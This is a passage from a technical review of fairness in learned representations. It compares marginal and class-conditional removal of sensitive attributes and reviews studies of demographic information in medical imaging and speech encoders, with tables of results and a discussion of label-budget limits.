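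The guarantee is of little use for tasks that the representation predicts badly, though Shen and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to deploy inaccurate predictors. It is also weaker when the groups have different rates of positive labels. In the loan example, any features that determine repayment must differ between the groups by at least 0.3, so α must be at least 0.3. But the guarantee applies to every predictor, including one trained on only 20 labels.

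To make both numbers small without knowing the later tasks, Shen and colleagues combine a self-supervised objective with a penalty on differences between the groups' features. In their experiments on tabular data and images, this made predictions fairer on tasks that were not used to train the encoder.

A data owner can only estimate such quantities from a sample. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) train an encoder on part of the data and use the rest to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on how much the features reveal about the sensitive attribute. This also limits the parity gap of every predictor. If the limit is too high, the method returns no encoder rather than trying another on the same data, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck. The guarantee covers only demographic parity and assumes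 that every task has the same population, so it would not protect applicants at the unusual bank branch.

### Two ways to remove group information

Parity can also be the wrong goal. Suppose a disease affects 60% of group A and 30% of group D, and a predictor must flag the same share of each group, say 45%. At best, out of every 100 people in each group, it finds 45 of the 60 who are ill in group A, while in group D it finds all 30 who are ill and wrongly flags 15 who are healthy. It therefore misses a quarter of the ill people in group A and none in group D. The error rate is 15% in each group, and no predictor that satisfies parity can bring the sum of the two rates below 30%, the difference between the disease rates.

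In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims that studies of "removing" a sensitive attribute often confuse. Marginal removal gives the features the same distribution in every group, which implies demographic parity. Class-conditional removal requires this only among people with the same label, which implies equalized odds and allows the groups to have different rates of positive labels.

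They compared the two on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To create large differences between the groups, they removed half the positive examples from the group in which positives were already rarer (women, for the X-rays). The table shows three of the seven tasks: predicting income from the Adult census records, a prediction task on a second tabular dataset called Dutch, and detecting edema, or fluid in the lungs, from X-rays.

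| Task and features | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, nothing removed | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, marginal removal | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, class-conditional removal | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, nothing removed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, marginal removal | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, class-conditional removal | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Edema, nothing removed | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
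| Edema, marginal removal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema, class-conditional removal | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On both tabular datasets, marginal removal nearly achieved parity but widened the equalized-odds gap and made the predictions much less accurate. Class-conditional removal narrowed the equalized-odds gap with little loss of accuracy.

On edema, even marginal removal narrowed both gaps. Probes could recover the patient's sex from the original features almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, which is far more information than the difference in disease rates would explain. Removal was incomplete, and probes could still recover sex afterward with an AUROC of about 0.6. Parikh and colleagues suggest that many of the benefits reported by earlier studies came from this kind of partial removal, which can discard unnecessary information about the group while keeping what the task needs.

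Class-conditional removal also has drawbacks. If a predictor detects 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups, a positive result means a 92% chance of disease in group A but only 77% in group D. A doctor would have to interpret the same result differently for the two groups. If ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the method can also hide that difference.

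Class-conditional removal needs the task's labels while the encoder is learning, so the resulting representation is specific to that task rather than general-purpose. But the method is more robust to changes in the population. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data in which the groups had equal rates of positive labels, then tested them as the rates diverged. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal removal, while the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03 with class-conditional removal.

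### Age, sex and race in medical encoders

These results suggest that a probe's ability to recover a sensitive attribute is poor evidence of unfairness. Sourget and colleagues' audit of six chest X-ray encoders supports this. Small neural networks trained on the features recovered patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.97, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for age, yet the encoders' accuracy at detecting disease varied more with age than with sex. Two-dimensional plots of the features showed no pattern for any of the attributes, so a developer relying on them would have wrongly concluded that the encoders held no demographic information.

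Fairness also depends on how people use the encoder. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study of one of the six encoders, in which pneumonia predictions were more biased with a linear probe than when the encoder compared images with short written descriptions. Nearest-neighbour classification and LoRA fine-tuning were less biased than either.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested whether removing demographic information from the frozen features of chest X-ray encoders helps patients. They adjusted the features slightly using LEACE, a method designed to stop linear classifiers from recovering chosen attributes, here sex, race and age, and then retrained the predictors. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a predictor labels patients with disease as healthy. The table shows how much higher this rate was in younger patients than in those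 aged 60 to 80.

| Age group | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, after removal | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |

Removal lowered AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on captioned medical images, and 0.01 for RAD-DINO, an encoder specific to radiology. The method did not account for disease labels, so it approximated marginal removal. The improvement therefore fits what Parikh and colleagues found on X-rays.

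The other groups benefited less clearly. With BiomedCLIP, patients over 80 went from slightly less underdiagnosis than the reference group to slightly more. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for this change included zero. With RAD-DINO, that gap hardly changed.

The removal was only partial, since a small neural network could still identify sex almost perfectly from the adjusted RAD-DINO features. The results come from three training runs per encoder on one dataset, and the researchers fitted the adjustment to all the patients, including those in the test set. In a second dataset, the original predictors had different gaps, with less underdiagnosis among patients aged 60 to 80 than among those aged 40 to 60. A correction that helps younger patients at one hospital therefore needs testing again elsewhere.

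In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) applied a stronger method to a self-supervised encoder for CT scans. They trained a VAE to re-encode the features and a second network to predict age and sex from the result, penalizing the VAE when those predictions were accurate. Afterwards, a linear classifier's AUROC for sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669, and the average error in estimating age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years. Predictions of lung cancer within one or two years remained as accurate as before, and differences in true-positive rates between groups shrank.

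They also deliberately corrupted the training labels of one sex. As they flipped more of the men's cancer labels, the gap in true-positive rates between men and women approached 1 with the original features but never exceeded 0.046 with the new ones. A predictor can learn a separate, wrong rule for men only if it can tell which patients are men. This protection could be useful where doctors have systematically underdiagnosed one group. Corrupted labels can still make a predictor equally bad for both sexes, so a small gap does not show that its predictions are good.

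### Speech encoders trained with and without transcripts

Pretraining without labels could make predictors more or less fair than supervised training does, and speech encoders allow a direct comparison. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) tested five self-supervised encoders and the encoder from Whisper, which was trained on transcribed speech. They trained linear probes to recognise phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, using recordings from 951 speakers. They trained each probe on equal numbers of speakers from the groups being compared.

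The table shows the overall score, where 1 is perfect, and the percentage difference in score between the groups with the best and worst results.

| Encoder | Overall score | Gender gap (%) | Age gap (%) | Dialect gap (%) | Ethnicity gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, base | 0.88 | 0.08 | 3.85 | 5.26 | 2.39 |
| WavLM, large | 0.91 | 0.64 | 2.74 | 4.48 | 2.43 |
| wav2vec 2.0, English | 0.87 | 0.21 | 4.18 | 7.70 | 3.46 |
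| wav2vec 2.0, multilingual | 0.90 | 0.21 | 3.02 | 6.23 | 2.34 |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.95 | 7.28 | 3.01 |
| Whisper | 0.88 | 0.03 | 3.51 | 6.33 | 1.90 |

Neither kind of training was clearly fairer. Whisper had the smallest gaps for gender and ethnicity, while the large WavLM encoder had the smallest gaps for age and dialect, where Whisper was in the middle. The ethnicity figures come from only 98 speakers. The researchers had fine-tuned the self-supervised encoders on transcribed speech before this test, though they found similar patterns without fine-tuning. Since the encoders differ in their training data as well as their objectives, the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning without labels.

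All six encoders had gaps for age and dialect even though the probes learned from balanced groups. Herron and colleagues consider two possible reasons. An encoder might place one group's phonemes in a different part of the feature space, so a boundary learned from other speakers falls in the wrong place. Or it might place them in the right area but scatter them more widely, so different phonemes overlap.

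Whether a disadvantaged group's features are shifted or scattered affects whose speech is worth labelling. If the features are shifted, a probe trained on that group can correct the problem, much as retraining the head can restore accuracy after a change in conditions. If they are scattered, a new probe helps much less. In the experiments, training a probe on a single group sometimes improved that group's results, but the same groups almost always did worst whichever speakers the probe was trained on. Groups with lower scores also had more widely scattered features. Herron and colleagues conclude that both problems exist and that scatter is probably the larger one. Fine-tuning designed to remove speaker information from the encoder's later layers did not reduce the scatter.

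In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) examine how encoders mix a speaker's voice with the meaning of the words. They generated 28,800 recordings of 24 artificial voices, varying in gender, age and accent, each speaking the same 120 sentences in ten styles. In real recordings, different groups rarely say exactly the same things.

The geometry is simplest with one direction in the feature space for meaning and one for voice. Suppose two groups of speakers are a distance δ apart along the voice direction, and a probe measures position along the meaning direction. If the angle between the directions is θ, the probe's average outputs for the two groups differ by

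δ · cos θ

even when the groups say the same sentences. The difference is zero at 90 degrees and half of δ at 60 degrees. A probe could avoid it by measuring along a slightly different direction at right angles to voice, but it would then pick up less of the meaning.

Across ten encoders, including self-supervised ones and Whisper, the overlap between voice and meaning correlated strongly (0.93) with the differences in probe outputs between groups. Some of this correlation is expected because the overlap appears in the formula for the difference. Adding a network that pushed the voice and meaning directions apart cut the overlap by 72% and roughly halved the differences between groups, which is more persuasive evidence that the overlap matters. However, training that network required labels for voice, text and style, and synthetic voices may differ from real speakers in ways that affect the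 results.

These angles are a more relevant measure for linear probes than the disentanglement scores that Locatello and colleagues used. Rotating the whole feature space can lower those scores by mixing the coordinates, but it doesn't change the angles.

### Groups with few labels

The medical and synthetic-image experiments trained predictors on thousands of labelled examples. With fewer labels, a predictor can become unfair by chance. Even if the label and the sensitive attribute are independent, their correlation in a random sample of *n* people is typically about 1/√*n* in size, which is 0.01 with 10,000 labels but 0.22 with 20. A probe can then learn the attribute as a shortcut. Disentanglement could be especially useful here, because a sparse predictor might ignore the attribute if the attribute had its own coordinate. However, Locatello and colleagues did not test fairness with few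 labels.

A small labelled sample may also include nobody from a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 20 people contains two of its members on average and none 12% of the time. When it contains none, the probe is trained only on other people, and it works for the missing group only if the features relate to the label in the same way for both.

Methods for correcting unfairness need data on these groups too. Class-conditional removal narrowed the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets that Parikh and colleagues tested. On the fifth, Communities & Crime, it widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28, probably because one of the subsets it had to match contained fewer than 80 examples. Anyone using such a method should count the labels for the sensitive attribute as part of the label budget.

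Checking whether a predictor is fair can take more labels than training it. Suppose its true-positive rate is about 80% in each of two groups. With 20 positive cases per group, the measured difference in rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 13 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the chest X-ray studies. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 512 positive cases per group. Pretraining can't reduce this requirement, because for a given true-positive rate the standard error depends only on the number of positive cases in the test. Even with 8,950 test images, Sourget and colleagues had too few positive cases among Asian patients, and among patients aged 18 to 25, to measure the encoders' performance precisely for either group.
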